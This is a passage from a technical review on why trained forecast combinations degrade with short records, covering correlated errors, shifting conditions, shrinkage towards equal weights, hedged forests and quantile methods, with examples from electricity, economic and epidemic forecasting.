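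Alur and colleagues also learned convex weights for combining two very different sources, their own system and the prices on a prediction market, where people bet on events. On 1,610 questions from busy markets, the market price scored 0.111 and the system 0.126. The combination gave the market two-thirds of the weight and scored 0.106, better than either. On the market questions in ForecastBench, the system scored 0.075, better than both the market at 0.097 and the combination at 0.079. The estimated weight on the system was 0.87, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 1.00, a range that includes both nearly equal weights and ignoring the market.

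## Why stacking degrades when the record is short

Bridgewater's researchers had only one weight to fit, and they still couldn't tell from their data whether their system should get less than half of the weight or all of it. An operator with sixteen models and a short record has a much harder problem. If the archive of past forecasts goes back only 60 days, it contains few cases for each number the stacker must fit, and many of those cases nearly repeat one another. Conditions and the forecasters may also have changed since the early part of the record.

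### Few cases for each fitted number

If we use one forecast a day, for 6 p.m., and treat the 60 days as independent, the earlier formula implies that estimating fifteen free weights adds about 34% to the expected squared error.

The tails are harder to estimate because few outcomes fall in them. On average, only three of 60 lie above the true 0.95 quantile. The QRA equation for that quantile, with its seventeen coefficients, fits at least seventeen outcomes exactly and leaves at most three above it. It therefore looks well calibrated on the combination window, even if the coefficients are useless for forecasting.

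With a 20-day record, the chance that no outcome lies above the true 0.95 quantile is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A forest can't recover the missing tail from such a record, because every quantile it predicts is a past outcome.

### Correlated errors

If demand was higher than forecast yesterday, it will probably be higher than forecast today. Suppose errors one day apart have correlation ρ, errors two days apart ρ², and so on. Compared with independent errors, the variance of the average error over a long record is larger by a factor of about

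1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

For estimating a shared bias, n days then provide only as much information as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent days. The loss is smaller when comparing the accuracy of two forecasters, because that comparison depends on squared errors. If the errors are normal with mean zero, their squares have correlation ρ², so ρ² replaces ρ in the formula.

| Correlation between consecutive days | Effective days out of 60, for estimating a bias | Effective days out of 60, for estimating a mean squared error |
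|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 36 |
| 0.7 | 11 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 6 |

Regression weights become less certain when both the errors and the differences between the forecasts persist. If each has a day-to-day correlation of 0.7, the variance of an estimated weight roughly triples. The 34% increase in error from estimating fifteen weights then becomes about 100%, and probably more with so few days of data.

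Using every hour adds less information than it seems to. Sixty days contain 1,440 hours, but if consecutive hourly errors have a correlation of 0.9, those hours give about as precise an estimate of a bias as 76 independent ones would.

Pooling many places has a similar limit. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of cases and deaths from many teams, one to four weeks ahead. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) trained combinations of these forecasts on the latest twelve weeks. A team that covered all 50 states would have 2,100 forecasts with known outcomes in that window, but only 600 distinct outcomes, all from the same three months of one epidemic.

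In a forest, neighbouring hours tend to end up in the same leaf. If a leaf of ten contains five hours from Monday afternoon and five from Tuesday afternoon, it holds closer to two independent observations than to ten. A minimum leaf size then gives less protection against noise than it would if the hours were independent.

### Changing conditions

A longer record would solve these problems if the relationship between forecasts and demand stayed the same. Suppose instead that new factories keep opening and the models' shared shortfall grows by 0.01 gigawatts a day. The operator corrects tomorrow's forecast by the average error over the latest n days. If daily errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.6 gigawatts, the noise in that average has variance 0.36/n. The average also lags behind tomorrow's shortfall by 0.01 × (n + 1)/2 gigawatts.

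| Days in the window | Squared error from noise | Squared error from the lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.073 |
| 10 | 0.036 | 0.003 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.029 |
| 60 | 0.006 | 0.093 | 0.099 |

The best window is about the cube root of 2 × 0.36/0.01², or 19 days. If the shortfall grew twice as fast, it would be 12 days. If consecutive errors had a correlation of 0.5, the noise would triple and the best window would be about 28 days. A ten-year archive wouldn't help this operator much, because most of it is out of date. A stacker with seventeen coefficients has more noise to average out, so it needs a longer window, which adds lag.

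Sudden changes can do more damage than gradual ones. Suppose two forecasters, A and B, predict quarterly GDP growth. In ordinary quarters, A's errors have a typical size of 0.4 percentage points and B's 0.6, and their errors are uncorrelated. Least-squares weights that sum to one, fitted to nineteen such quarters, give A a weight of 0.69. If the window also includes one pandemic quarter in which A's forecast was 10 points too high and B's was 9 points too high, A's weight drops to −0.20 and B's rises to 1.20.

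B receives this weight because its error was slightly smaller in the pandemic quarter, which neither forecaster anticipated. In later ordinary quarters, the new weights have a mean squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.13 for equal weights. Requiring convex weights would reduce the error to 0.36, but B would still receive all the weight. The distortion would last until the pandemic quarter left the window, which takes five years with a twenty-quarter window.

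Conflitti and colleagues, Genre and colleagues, and Elliott and Liao all ran their GDP forecast experiments on data from before the pandemic, so their results can't show how much the pandemic distorted estimated weights in practice.

Epidemics change direction within weeks. In July 2021, at the start of the Delta wave, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the US hub to predict rapid growth in cases, and it had by far the best score. It kept predicting growth as the wave began to recede, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. The trained combination raised the model's weight just as its forecasts were getting worse. The same thing happened with another model in the Omicron wave of January 2022.

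Ray and colleagues also calculated, in hindsight, the weights that would have been best each week. These weights were only weakly correlated from one week to the next, so even an exact estimate of last month's best weights would have been a poor guide to this month's.

### Forecasters who join, leave or change

Suppose the sixteenth model joined the operator's group 15 days ago. Only 15 of the 60 days then have forecasts from all sixteen models, and a regression with an intercept has seventeen coefficients to fit. The operator can discard the other 45 days, leave out the new model, or estimate its missing forecasts. A simple average can include the new model from its first day.

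When a model becomes unavailable, convex weights are the easiest to adjust. If three models have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is lost, the operator can rescale the other two proportionally to 0.6 and 0.4. Other linear weights may make no sense after such a loss. In the earlier example with weights of 1.28 and −0.28, losing the first model leaves only a negative weight. A forest has no forecaster weights to rescale, so the operator must retrain it without the missing model or supply a substitute forecast.

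Improving one of the models can also make a stacker worse. Suppose model A has 60% of the weight and has been 0.5 gigawatts too low, so the stacker's intercept adds 0.3 gigawatts to compensate. If A's developers fix the bias, the combination will be 0.3 gigawatts too high until the stacker has been refitted on enough new cases. A forest has the same problem, because it matches A's corrected forecasts to past hours when A forecast the same values but demand was higher.

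In the US hub, the trained combination used the ten forecasters with the best recent scores. Over the period studied, 31 different forecasters appeared in the top ten for cases, and 34 for deaths. The combination predicted cases well for many months while LNQ-ens1, a strong forecaster, was taking part. When LNQ-ens1 left in June 2021, much of the weight moved to Karlen-pypm, shortly before the Delta wave.

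Rankings can also change between seasons. FluSight, a project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, collects forecasts of weekly hospital admissions for influenza. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) reports that 26 teams took part in each season, but only 13 modelling groups submitted enough forecasts for evaluation in both. The table gives scores relative to a naive forecast, and lower scores are better.

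| Entry | 2021–22 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| CMU-TimeSeries | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| FluSight's combined forecast | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| PSI-DICE | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| SGroup-RandomForest | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | 1.02 | 0.61 |

MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH went from slightly worse than the naive forecast in the first season to first place in the second, so weights based on the first season would have given it too little influence. They would still have favored CMU-TimeSeries and PSI-DICE, which were among the three best individual entries in both seasons. The random forest in the table was one of the competing entries, so its scores don't show how well a forest would combine the others.

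The effect of a changing group of models is often hard to separate from the effect of changing conditions. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* describes a combination that contained 3.03 models on average. The first Omicron wave was the only time all four teams contributed, and it was also when the combination performed worst. This wave may simply have been the hardest to forecast, so the fourth model did not necessarily do any harm.

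### How linear stackers and forests fail

The weights of a linear stacker vary widely when it is fitted to few cases. If two similar models' forecasts typically differ by 0.2 gigawatts and the combined forecast has a typical error of 0.5 gigawatts, the weight estimated from 20 independent days has a standard error of about 0.5/(0.2 × √20), or 0.56. If the best weight is 0.5, the estimate could easily fall below zero or above one.

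On a typical day, a weight that is wrong by 0.56 moves the forecast by only 0.11 gigawatts. If the two models differ by 1.0 gigawatts, the same mistake moves it by 0.56 gigawatts. A linear stacker's wrong weight can therefore go unnoticed for weeks and then cause a large error on the first day the models disagree strongly, which may be when the operator most needs a good forecast.

A forest fails in the opposite way, by hardly responding to the forecasts. Suppose demand is spread evenly between 18 and 22 gigawatts and every base forecast is perfect, so their simple average is perfect too. A tree with at least ten cases in each leaf can only divide a short record into a few groups and forecast the mean of each. The table gives the error due to the width of the groups, assuming they are equally wide.

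| Past cases | Largest number of leaves | Standard deviation of the error (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.58 |
| 60 | 6 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 40 | 0.03 |

With ten cases the tree can't make any cuts, so it forecasts 20 gigawatts every day, even if all sixteen models forecast 22. With twenty cases it forecasts either 19 or 21. Averaging many trees with different cuts smooths these steps, but the forest's forecast still moves closer to the overall distribution of recent demand as the record gets shorter.

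This failure may not show up in coverage. A forest without cuts gives an interval that spans most of recent demand, so many outcomes will fall inside it as long as demand stays in its recent range, even though the interval uses no information from the base forecasts. The problem would show up in the Winkler score, which also penalizes wide intervals.

These calculations describe what a forest should do with a short record, but there is little evidence from real forecasts. Dudek trained his forest on twenty hours, but he picked them from at least six months of data. Bosch and colleagues varied the number of past windows but didn't test a forest. Cornell and colleagues varied the length of the record only for forests used as base forecasters.

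A direct test would train the same forest stacker on the archive cut to different lengths, for example 30, 60 and 120 days, and score each resulting stacker on the same later period. *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts* uses a similar design, training on either 2015 alone or 2007 to 2015 and testing on 2016. Its shorter record still covers a full year, so it contains every season.

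### Overfitting and instability

A stacker *overfits* when it does well in the combination window and poorly afterwards. It is *unstable* when its forecasts jump after the operator refits it on slightly different data. A stacker that is fitted once and never refitted can overfit badly, but it can't be unstable in this sense.

The operator can measure overfitting by comparing the stacker's error with the simple average's in both periods. Suppose the stacker's mean absolute error is 0.30 gigawatts in the combination window and 0.50 in the following two months, while the average's error rises from 0.40 to 0.45. The ratio of the stacker's error to the average's then rises from 0.75 to 1.11. Using the ratio removes most of the effect of the later period being harder to forecast. If the stacker is a forest, its error in the combination window should be calculated from out-of-bag forecasts or, better,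 from the rolling procedure, because its in-sample errors are always too small.

The operator can measure instability by giving the same base forecasts to two fits of the same stacker, such as yesterday's and today's, and averaging the absolute differences between their quantiles. If one fit gives 19.0, 20.0 and 21.0 gigawatts for the 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 quantiles and the other gives 19.4, 20.1 and 21.8, the average difference is 0.43 gigawatts. Using the same inputs matters because the stacked forecast should change when the base forecasts do.

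Comparing weights instead of forecasts can exaggerate instability. If two models nearly always agree, their weights can change from 3 and −2 to −1 and 2 with almost no effect on the combined forecast. The operator should also grow a forest twice on the same data with different random seeds. Any difference between the two comes from the random construction of the trees, and adding trees will reduce it.

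Average accuracy doesn't measure how stable successive forecasts are. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (Van Belle, Wen and colleagues, 2026) simulates two forecasters that each issue three successive forecasts for the same period. One moves steadily towards the truth, and the other overshoots it from alternating sides. Their continuous ranked probability scores are nearly identical at every horizon, but the average distance between the quantiles of successive forecasts is 2.0 and then 1.0 for the steady forecaster, and 6.0 and then 3.0 for the other.

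In the simulation, a shopkeeper used these forecasts to order stock and paid a penalty for changing an order. With a low profit margin, the steady forecasts brought in 2.1% more profit when the shopkeeper chose the most profitable order at each step. When the shopkeeper waited for the last forecast before ordering, the two sets of forecasts were equally profitable. Van Belle and colleagues studied updates that arrive as the target date approaches, not refits of a stacker, but an operator who starts and stops power stations would face similar costs if each refit changed tomorrow's forecast.

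### Trained combinations in epidemics

Researchers have compared trained and untrained combinations on several epidemics, where records are short and conditions change quickly. None of these combinations used a forest. Most of the tests score forecasts with the weighted interval score, which is twice the pinball loss averaged over the available quantiles.

Ray and colleagues fitted a single number each week that controlled how strongly a forecaster's weight depended on its recent score. If that number was zero, all the selected forecasters had equal weight. The researchers weighted ten forecasters over the latest twelve weeks and combined their quantiles using either a weighted mean or a weighted median. They chose these settings using forecasts up to April 2021, then tested them unchanged from May 2021 to March 2022.

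In the test period, training the combination improved forecasts of US deaths but worsened forecasts of cases. For deaths, the trained combination beat the plain median of all forecasters nearly every week. Ray and colleagues think this is mainly because rising cases give early warning of rising deaths. The best models of deaths used that information and could predict turning points, whereas the best models of cases often continued the recent trend.

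The same method did worse than the plain median for both cases and deaths in Europe. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so many countries had forecasts from only a few of the top ten models. The plain median used every model available.

Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *The influence of ensemble size and composition* by selecting models separately for each country. They used 52 weekly forecast dates from March 2021 to March 2022 in Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France. At each date they ranked the models by their performance over the past four weeks and kept the best three, five, eight or ten. They then combined the chosen models with a mean or a median, using either equal weights or weights inversely proportional to recent scores.

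No version consistently beat the plain median of all the models. Averaged over the countries, most scores were close to the median's, and the forecasts that did worse by a larger margin were of deaths. The clearest gain was in forecasts of cases in Poland, but the models selected there were not distinctive, so the gain may be due to chance.

Becker and colleagues also scored many fixed groups of models. Some small groups beat the full set, so better combinations existed, but the four-week record was not enough to identify them in time. The number of models in a group mattered more than which models it contained, and most of the improvement came as groups grew from two models to four.

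A related problem arises in *nowcasting*, which estimates the final value of a recent count before all the reports have arrived. In *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts*, Amaral, Wolffram and colleagues (2025) combined eight models of COVID-19 hospitalisations in Germany. They trained on up to 90 days and tested on 81 days between February and April 2022. Because they treated a value as final only after 40 days, the first combinations had just 30 days of complete data.

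The simplest method did best. It made each model's weight inversely proportional to its past score, with nothing further to fit, but it improved on the simple average by too little to mean much. A more flexible method fitted how strongly the weights should depend on past scores and also rescaled the combined quantiles, but all four variants did worse than the simple average on national data. Its weights sometimes jumped from one day to the next, apparently because two quite different settings fitted the past about equally well. Quantile regression with unconstrained weights, the approach closest to QRA, behaved so badly that the researchers abandoned it.

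With sixteen times as many cases for the German states, the flexible version did very slightly better than the simple average, but with six times as many for age groups, it again did worse. The extra cases came from the same days, so they were far from independent.

Coverage improved more reliably than the scores did. Most individual models gave intervals that were too narrow, and the trained combinations widened them, for example by giving little weight at the upper quantile to a model that tended to forecast too low.

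Dengue forecasts from northern Peru allow a comparison over a longer test period. In *Multi-model approach to understand and predict past and future dengue epidemic dynamics*, Mills, Falconi-Agapito and colleagues (2025) forecast monthly cases one month ahead in 14 provinces from 2018 to 2021. They combined six models and refitted the trained weights every month on the preceding twelve months. One version used the same weights in every province, and the other fitted separate weights for each province. They scored the forecasts on the logarithm of cases.

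| Combination | Weighted interval score | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.34 | 95.2% |
| Simple average | 0.35 | 87.8% |
| Trained weights shared by all provinces | 0.36 | 92.4% |
| Trained weights for each province | 0.37 | 91.1% |

This order fits the explanation that stacking does worse when it has too few cases to learn from, since separate weights for a province were trained on only twelve monthly outcomes, while shared weights used 168. But the differences were small, and the trained weights had better coverage than the simple average. The shared weights were also about as good as the median at predicting a province's first outbreak of the year a month ahead.

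### Lucky winners in short tests

A short record usually means a short test window, in which a stacker can come first by chance. Suppose ten stackers are exactly as accurate as the simple average, and the daily difference between each stacker's loss and the simple average's has a standard deviation of 30% of the simple average's typical loss. Over 25 independent days, the mean difference has a standard error of 30%/√25, or 6%. If the ten measured differences are independent of each other, the best stacker will seem to beat the simple average by about 9%, because the highest of ten normal draws is typically 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

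| Independent test days | Standard error for one stacker | Expected lead of the luckiest of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6% | 9% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
| 400 | 1.5% | 2% |

Real stackers learn from the same data, so chance affects them in similar ways and the lead of the best is usually smaller. Correlation between days makes the lead larger. If the differences in loss have a correlation of 0.5 from one day to the next, 25 days give about as much information as eight independent days, and the expected lead rises to about 16%. The operator would need 900 independent days for a true advantage of 2% to be as large as two standard errors.

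The German nowcasts were tested on 81 days, but each daily figure was a seven-day total, so consecutive figures shared six days of data. The test period contained fewer than twelve separate weeks, all from one winter and spring. A slight lead over the simple average in such a short test is weak evidence that a set of weights is better.

A longer test can still mislead if conditions change afterwards. During the US hub's development period of about nine months, trained combinations beat untrained ones for both cases and deaths, but the result for cases reversed over the next ten months. Ray and colleagues could see the reversal because they had fixed their methods before those ten months began. If they had kept adjusting the settings to fit the latest data, they might have found a version that appeared to work throughout.

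The final choice between methods can also overfit. *A decoupled ensemble framework for real-time nowcasting of COVID-19 case numbers* (Xiong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) had ten models of Hong Kong's cases but only one month of validation data, June 2022. It used that month to decide how many models to combine, and weighted the chosen models equally to avoid fitting weights to such a short period.

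### When training helped despite a short record

The US death forecasts show that twelve weeks of data can be enough to train a combination. A few forecasters, including Karlen-pypm and UMass-MechBayes, were consistently good at predicting deaths, so past scores were a useful guide to future ones. The method also had only one number to fit and could use data from all the states to fit it. In November 2021 the hub adopted the trained combination as its official forecast of deaths.

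Ray and colleagues later found that capping any one forecaster's weight at 20% or 30% would have greatly improved the trained combination's forecasts of cases, mostly around the peaks of waves. They chose this remedy after seeing the failures, so the improvement is less convincing than a result on new data. A cap of 10%, which gave the ten selected forecasters equal weight, didn't help.

Training can also help when it corrects an individual model instead of choosing between models. In the German nowcasts, Amaral and colleagues rescaled each model's quantiles using its errors from at most the past 90 days. This improved the average score of almost every model and brought coverage closer to the stated level. Adding provisional values for days with incomplete counts helped further, because those were the most recent days.

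Yet averaging the corrected models gave worse scores than averaging the originals. Amaral and colleagues suggest that applying the same correction to every model made their forecasts more alike, so fewer of their errors cancelled out. Correcting the average didn't improve its score either, perhaps because there was so little left to correct that errors in estimating the correction offset any gain.

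## Designs that keep a stacker close to the average

An operator with a short record has options between the simple average and an unrestricted stacker. Six designs limit how far a stacker can move from the average, or delay its use until there is good evidence for it. No published study appears to test any of them with a quantile random forest as the stacker, so the case for using them with a forest rests on results from other models.

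| Design | Problem it addresses | Closest test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink weights towards equality | Noisy weights | Linear weights on economic surveys and retail sales | Someone must choose how much to shrink |
| Limit the sum of absolute weights | Large weights of opposite sign | Weights on the trees inside a forest | Hard to extend to quantiles |
| Average first, then fit quantiles | Too many coefficients per quantile | Linear quantile regression on electricity prices | Ignores which forecaster is high and which is low |
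| Train on the outcome minus the average | A forest's limited range and wide leaves | A forest trained on a regression's errors | Assumes that outcomes rise one for one with the average |
| Pool many series or simulate them | Too few cases | Boosted trees trained on synthetic epidemics | The extra series may not resemble the real one |
| Switch only after a set lead | Lucky winners in short tests | Similar rules for selecting forecasters | Delays a real improvement |

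### Shrinking the weights towards equality

Ordinary ridge regression pulls every weight towards zero, which makes little sense here because weights of zero forecast a demand of zero. *Egalitarian ridge* pulls them towards 1/M instead. It chooses the weights that minimise

sum of squared errors + λ × [(w₁ − 1/M)² + … + (w_M − 1/M)²]

With λ = 0 this is least squares, and with a very large λ it is the simple average.

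Take the earlier pair of similar models, where 20 days of data gave the estimated weight a standard error of 0.56, and suppose the best weight on the first model is 0.7. Equal weights miss it by 0.2, a squared mistake of 0.04. Least squares has an expected squared mistake of 0.31. If the operator keeps only a fraction c of the estimated departure from 0.5, the expected squared mistake is

(1 − c)² × 0.04 + c² × 0.31

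The squared mistake is lowest, at 0.035, when c = 0.11. Shrinkage removes nearly all the harm from estimating the weight, but the result is barely better than equal weights. With 400 days, the best c rises to 0.72 and the squared mistake falls to 0.011. However, the best c depends on the best weight, which the operator doesn't know.

Diebold and Shin (2018), in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, found the same pattern in forecasts of euro-area GDP growth by 23 experts. They fitted the weights on at most 20 quarters of data, tried 200 values of λ, and reported the one that did best on the test data. Even with this hindsight, egalitarian ridge only matched the simple average's root mean squared error of 1.50, because the best λ was so large that it made the weights equal.

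Diebold and Shin's *partially egalitarian lasso* did better. It starts with a lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many weights to zero, and then shrinks the remaining weights towards equality. With penalties chosen in hindsight, its error was 1.40. It kept about three of the 23 forecasters on average and, in effect, gave them equal weights. They therefore also tested a rule that needs no penalty. Each quarter, it uses the group of up to six forecasters whose average did best over the previous 20 quarters. Its error was only 1.44, even though it compares 145,498 averages on 20 outcomes.

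*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) extended the test to 2025. The table gives root mean squared errors relative to the simple average.

| Method | 2000–2016 | 2017–2025 | 2017–2025 without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partially egalitarian lasso, best penalty for each period in hindsight | 0.930 | 0.995 | 0.960 |
| The same, keeping the best penalty for 2000–2016 | 0.930 | 1.065 | 1.214 |
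| The same, penalty chosen from past data | 0.964 | 1.027 | 1.134 |
| Best past average of up to six forecasters | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.932 |

In the later period, the lasso did worse than the simple average unless someone chose the penalty in hindsight. The best-average rule kept a small lead, but 36 quarters are too few to rule out chance.

Shin also had an AI coding agent search for better methods in three runs totaling 661 experiments. On the data used for the search, the three resulting methods had errors 14%, 49% and 19% lower than the simple average's. On the later data, the first two still beat the average, by 5% and 19%, but the third's error was 9% higher.

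The most successful method corrects its forecast by 80% of the latest error, but that error isn't known when the survey closes. For example, experts forecast growth to the third quarter of 2007 in the first quarter of that year, but the test lets a method use the outcome for the second quarter. An analyst could make the same correction by waiting for that outcome. All the fitted methods in the table also have this advantage over the simple average.

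Shrinkage can also apply to whole distributions. Diebold, Shin and Zhang, in *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020), combined experts' distributions for euro-area inflation, and the combinations did better than every individual expert. From the 2008 recession onwards, the combinations tended to move probability from the centre to the tails, which corrected the experts' overconfidence.

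Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, shrink convex weights towards *prior weights* based on past accuracy, which need not be equal. In the simplest version, the weights minimise

w₁²(f₁ − f̄)² + … + w_M²(f_M − f̄)² + λ × (distance from the prior weights)

where f̄ is the simple average. The first part reduces the weight of any forecast that is far from the others today. The second part limits that effect for forecasters with a good record.

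Su and colleagues tested the method on 154 series of Walmart sales from the M5 competition, in which teams forecast 28 days at once. They used the first 21 days to learn the weights and the last seven to test them. The table shows the change in error relative to the simple average.

| Teams combined | Shrinkage method | Prior weights alone | Ridge stacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2.3% | +0.8% | +24% |
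| 10 | −4.7% | −0.1% | +58% |
| 15 | −4.5% | −2.3% | +166% |
| 20 | −4.2% | −2.6% | +554% |
| 50 | −6.2% | −4.2% | +115% |

The ridge stacker shrinks its weights towards zero and allows them to be negative. It did worst with 20 teams, when it had almost as many coefficients as days of data. The earlier formula for least squares also gives a very large error in that case.

These results show that constrained weights can help even when fitted to only three weeks of data, but the results cover a single test week. The weights also used three weeks of sales that the teams hadn't seen when they made their forecasts, and a simple average can't use that information.

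On US economic surveys with 16 quarters of history, the shrinkage method's error was 2.5% to 5.7% below the simple average's. The unconstrained ridge stacker was 43% to 72% worse on average, but even with this short record it had the lowest error of all the methods for one-quarter-ahead changes in unemployment.

### Limiting the size of the weights

Convex weights can't be negative, but negative weights are sometimes useful. Beck, Kozbur and Wolf (2023), in *Hedging Forecast Combinations With an Application to the Random Forest*, allow them but limit their size. The weights must sum to one, and their absolute values must sum to at most a chosen number κ. Setting κ = 1 makes the combination convex, and an infinite κ removes the limit. With κ = 2, the negative weights can total no less than −0.5 and the positive ones no more than 1.5.

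The earlier weights of 1.28 and −0.28 satisfy this limit because their absolute values sum to 1.56, while weights of 3 and −2 exceed it with a sum of 5. The limit also restricts the combined forecast. If the operator's sixteen forecasts run from 19.1 to 21.4 gigawatts, κ = 2 keeps the combination between 17.95 and 22.55. It could therefore reach a demand of 21.9, which no convex combination could, but a badly estimated weight can't move it to 30.

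Beck and colleagues used this limit to weight the 500 trees of a random forest, which normally have equal weights. They tested the *hedged random forest* on 14 datasets that weren't time series, with 200 to 5,000 training cases. It did worse than the ordinary forest on only one dataset, by no more than 6%. On two others, it reduced the root mean squared error by more than 25% with at least 400 training cases. The gains were largest with small training sets. Values of κ between 1.5 and 2.5 gave similar results, all better than κ = 1.

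At first, the method failed to beat equal weights on time series. A later version, from Beck, Kozbur and Wolf's *(Forecasting Inflation With) The Hedged Random Forest*, beat them on six measures of US and Swiss inflation from 1990 to March 2025. Averaged over horizons of up to a year, its errors were 3% to 8% lower than the ordinary forest's. This version weights recent errors so heavily that the data amount to about 12 equally weighted months, far too few to estimate 500 free weights. It therefore also shrinks the estimated variances and covariances towards common values, for which equal weights are best.

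The trees weighted in these experiments differ by chance, whereas sixteen forecasting models can have lasting differences in accuracy. Beck and colleagues list a quantile version as future work, and negative weights make that version difficult. If tree 1 in the eight-day example has a weight of 1.5 and tree 2 has −0.5, day 8 has a weight of −1/6. The running total of weights then reaches 1.17 at an outcome of 108 and falls back to 1 at 115, so it no longer describes a probability distribution.

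### Averaging before fitting the quantiles

The *quantile regression machine* (QRM) averages the base forecasts first and uses the average as the only predictor:

combined quantile = b₀(τ) + b₁(τ) × simple average

QRM has only two coefficients per quantile, so it avoids most of the overfitting that makes quantile regression averaging (QRA) fail on very short records. It can correct a bias that the models share, but it can't give more weight to the better models.

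Maciejowska, Serafin and Uniejewski (2023) argue in *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach* that extra forecasts can make QRA less accurate because each one adds a coefficient to estimate and highly correlated forecasts add little information. They cite a 2019 study in which QRM did better than QRA. The forecasts in that study came from one model fitted to different lengths of history, so they were probably very similar, which favours averaging.

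Maciejowska and colleagues forecast German and Polish electricity prices with a single model fitted to 673 lengths of history. They used six of these forecasts for QRA and QRM, and summarised all 673 in a few uncorrelated *factors* for another group of methods. They fitted the quantiles on the latest 182 days. For each hour of the day, they tested whether the intervals missed as often as they should and whether the misses were independent from day to day. The table shows how many of the 24 hours passed for 98% intervals.

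| Method | German day-ahead | German intraday | Polish day-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average plus past errors | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| QRA on six forecasts | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| QRM on their average | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| QRM with factors | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| QRM with factors and standardisation | 19 | 22 | 19 |

QRM did slightly better than QRA, but *standardisation* made a much bigger difference. Standardisation expresses each hour's forecasts and outcome as distances from the forecasts' mean, in units of the forecasts' standard deviation. A quantile 1.5 standard deviations above the mean is therefore £3 above it when the standard deviation is £2, and £9 above it when the standard deviation is £6. The interval widens when the forecasts disagree, but it can be much too narrow when they agree on a wrong value.

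More predictors can help. Using up to six factors improved the forecasts, perhaps because the factors were uncorrelated and summarised far more than six forecasts.

### Training the forest on departures from the average

Subtracting the average can also help a forest. The operator would train it on

departure = outcome − simple average

and add its predicted departure to the new simple average. On the eight days of the earlier example, the departures were 3, 3, 4, 3, 4, 2, 4 and 4. If A now forecasts 130 and B forecasts 134, their average is 132. Whatever cuts the trees make, the predicted departure lies between 2 and 4, so the forecast lies between 134 and 136. The original forest forecast 115.75.

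The change also helps within the familiar range. The table keeps the original trees and replaces only the outcomes in their leaves.

| New forecasts | Simple average | Forest trained on outcomes | Forest trained on departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 104, B 108 | 106 | 107.6 | 109.3 |
| A 130, B 134 | 132 | 115.75 | 136 |

In the first row, days with lower forecasts no longer pull the stacked forecast down, because each departure is relative to its own day's average. The interval from the 10% to the 90% quantile also narrows from 102–115 to 108–110. But the effective sample size hasn't changed, so coverage is probably still far below 80%.

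If the record is too short for any cuts, a forest trained on demand forecasts the mean of past demand. A forest trained on departures from the simple average instead forecasts that average plus its mean past error. If the average is unbiased and its errors are independent, this correction increases the expected squared error by 1/n, or 5% with 20 cases and 1.7% with 60. The operator could reduce this increase by adding only part of the predicted departure.

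The departures are also harder to predict than the outcomes. In the example, their variance is 0.48, compared with 58.1 for the outcomes, because the simple average explains most of the variation. The remaining patterns are weak, so a forest with small leaves could easily fit noise. Useful predictors would probably include the differences between forecasts and the time of day.

Training on departures from the simple average assumes that the typical error is the same size at every level of demand. If the models are always 3% too low, the shortfall is 3 when demand is 100 and 6 when it is 200. Training on the ratio of the outcome to the average would handle that case better. The upper end of the forest's interval also can't be further above the simple average than the largest past departure, so a price spike that none of the base forecasters anticipates would still fall outside the interval.

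The closest evidence with a forest is the success of Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu in training one on a linear regression's errors, but their predictors weren't forecasts of the outcome. For linear stackers, training on departures is closely related to shrinking towards equality. If each weight is 1/M plus some change, then

outcome − combination = departure − (change₁ × f₁ + … + change_M × f_M)

so an ordinary penalty on the changes pulls the weights towards 1/M. The third method from Shin's AI search used a regression of this kind for 30% of its forecast and did worse than the simple average on later data. But the method had many other parts, so this says little about the design itself. A direct test would be to repeat Dudek's electricity experiments with the forest trained on departures.

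### Pooling series and simulating new ones

An operator with a short record could also train one stacker on many regions' forecasts. If the stacker is a forest, the operator would first need to put the departures on a common scale, for example by dividing them by each region's typical error. Otherwise, a leaf could mix errors from a small town with errors from a whole country. Even with a common scale, the regions would share the same few weeks of weather.

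Simulation can provide conditions that the real record lacks. Murph, Beesley and colleagues (2026), in *A disease-agnostic approach to ensemble learning for infectious disease forecasting*, created *epiFFORMA*, a version of FFORMA for new epidemics that have no history of past forecasts. They trained it in four steps:

1. Simulate 60,000 epidemics, using a standard model in which people move from susceptible to infected to recovered.
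2. Cut each simulated epidemic at a random point, and apply nine simple forecasting models to the part before the cut.
3. Calculate features of that part, such as its recent growth and the time since its peak.
4. Train boosted trees to turn the features into convex weights that give accurate forecasts.

The stacker weights forecasts by their rank rather than by the model that produced them. The lowest of the nine forecasts gets one weight, the second lowest another, and so on. The trees can therefore learn when to give more weight to the middle forecasts and when to give more to the extremes, without learning which model is unreliable.

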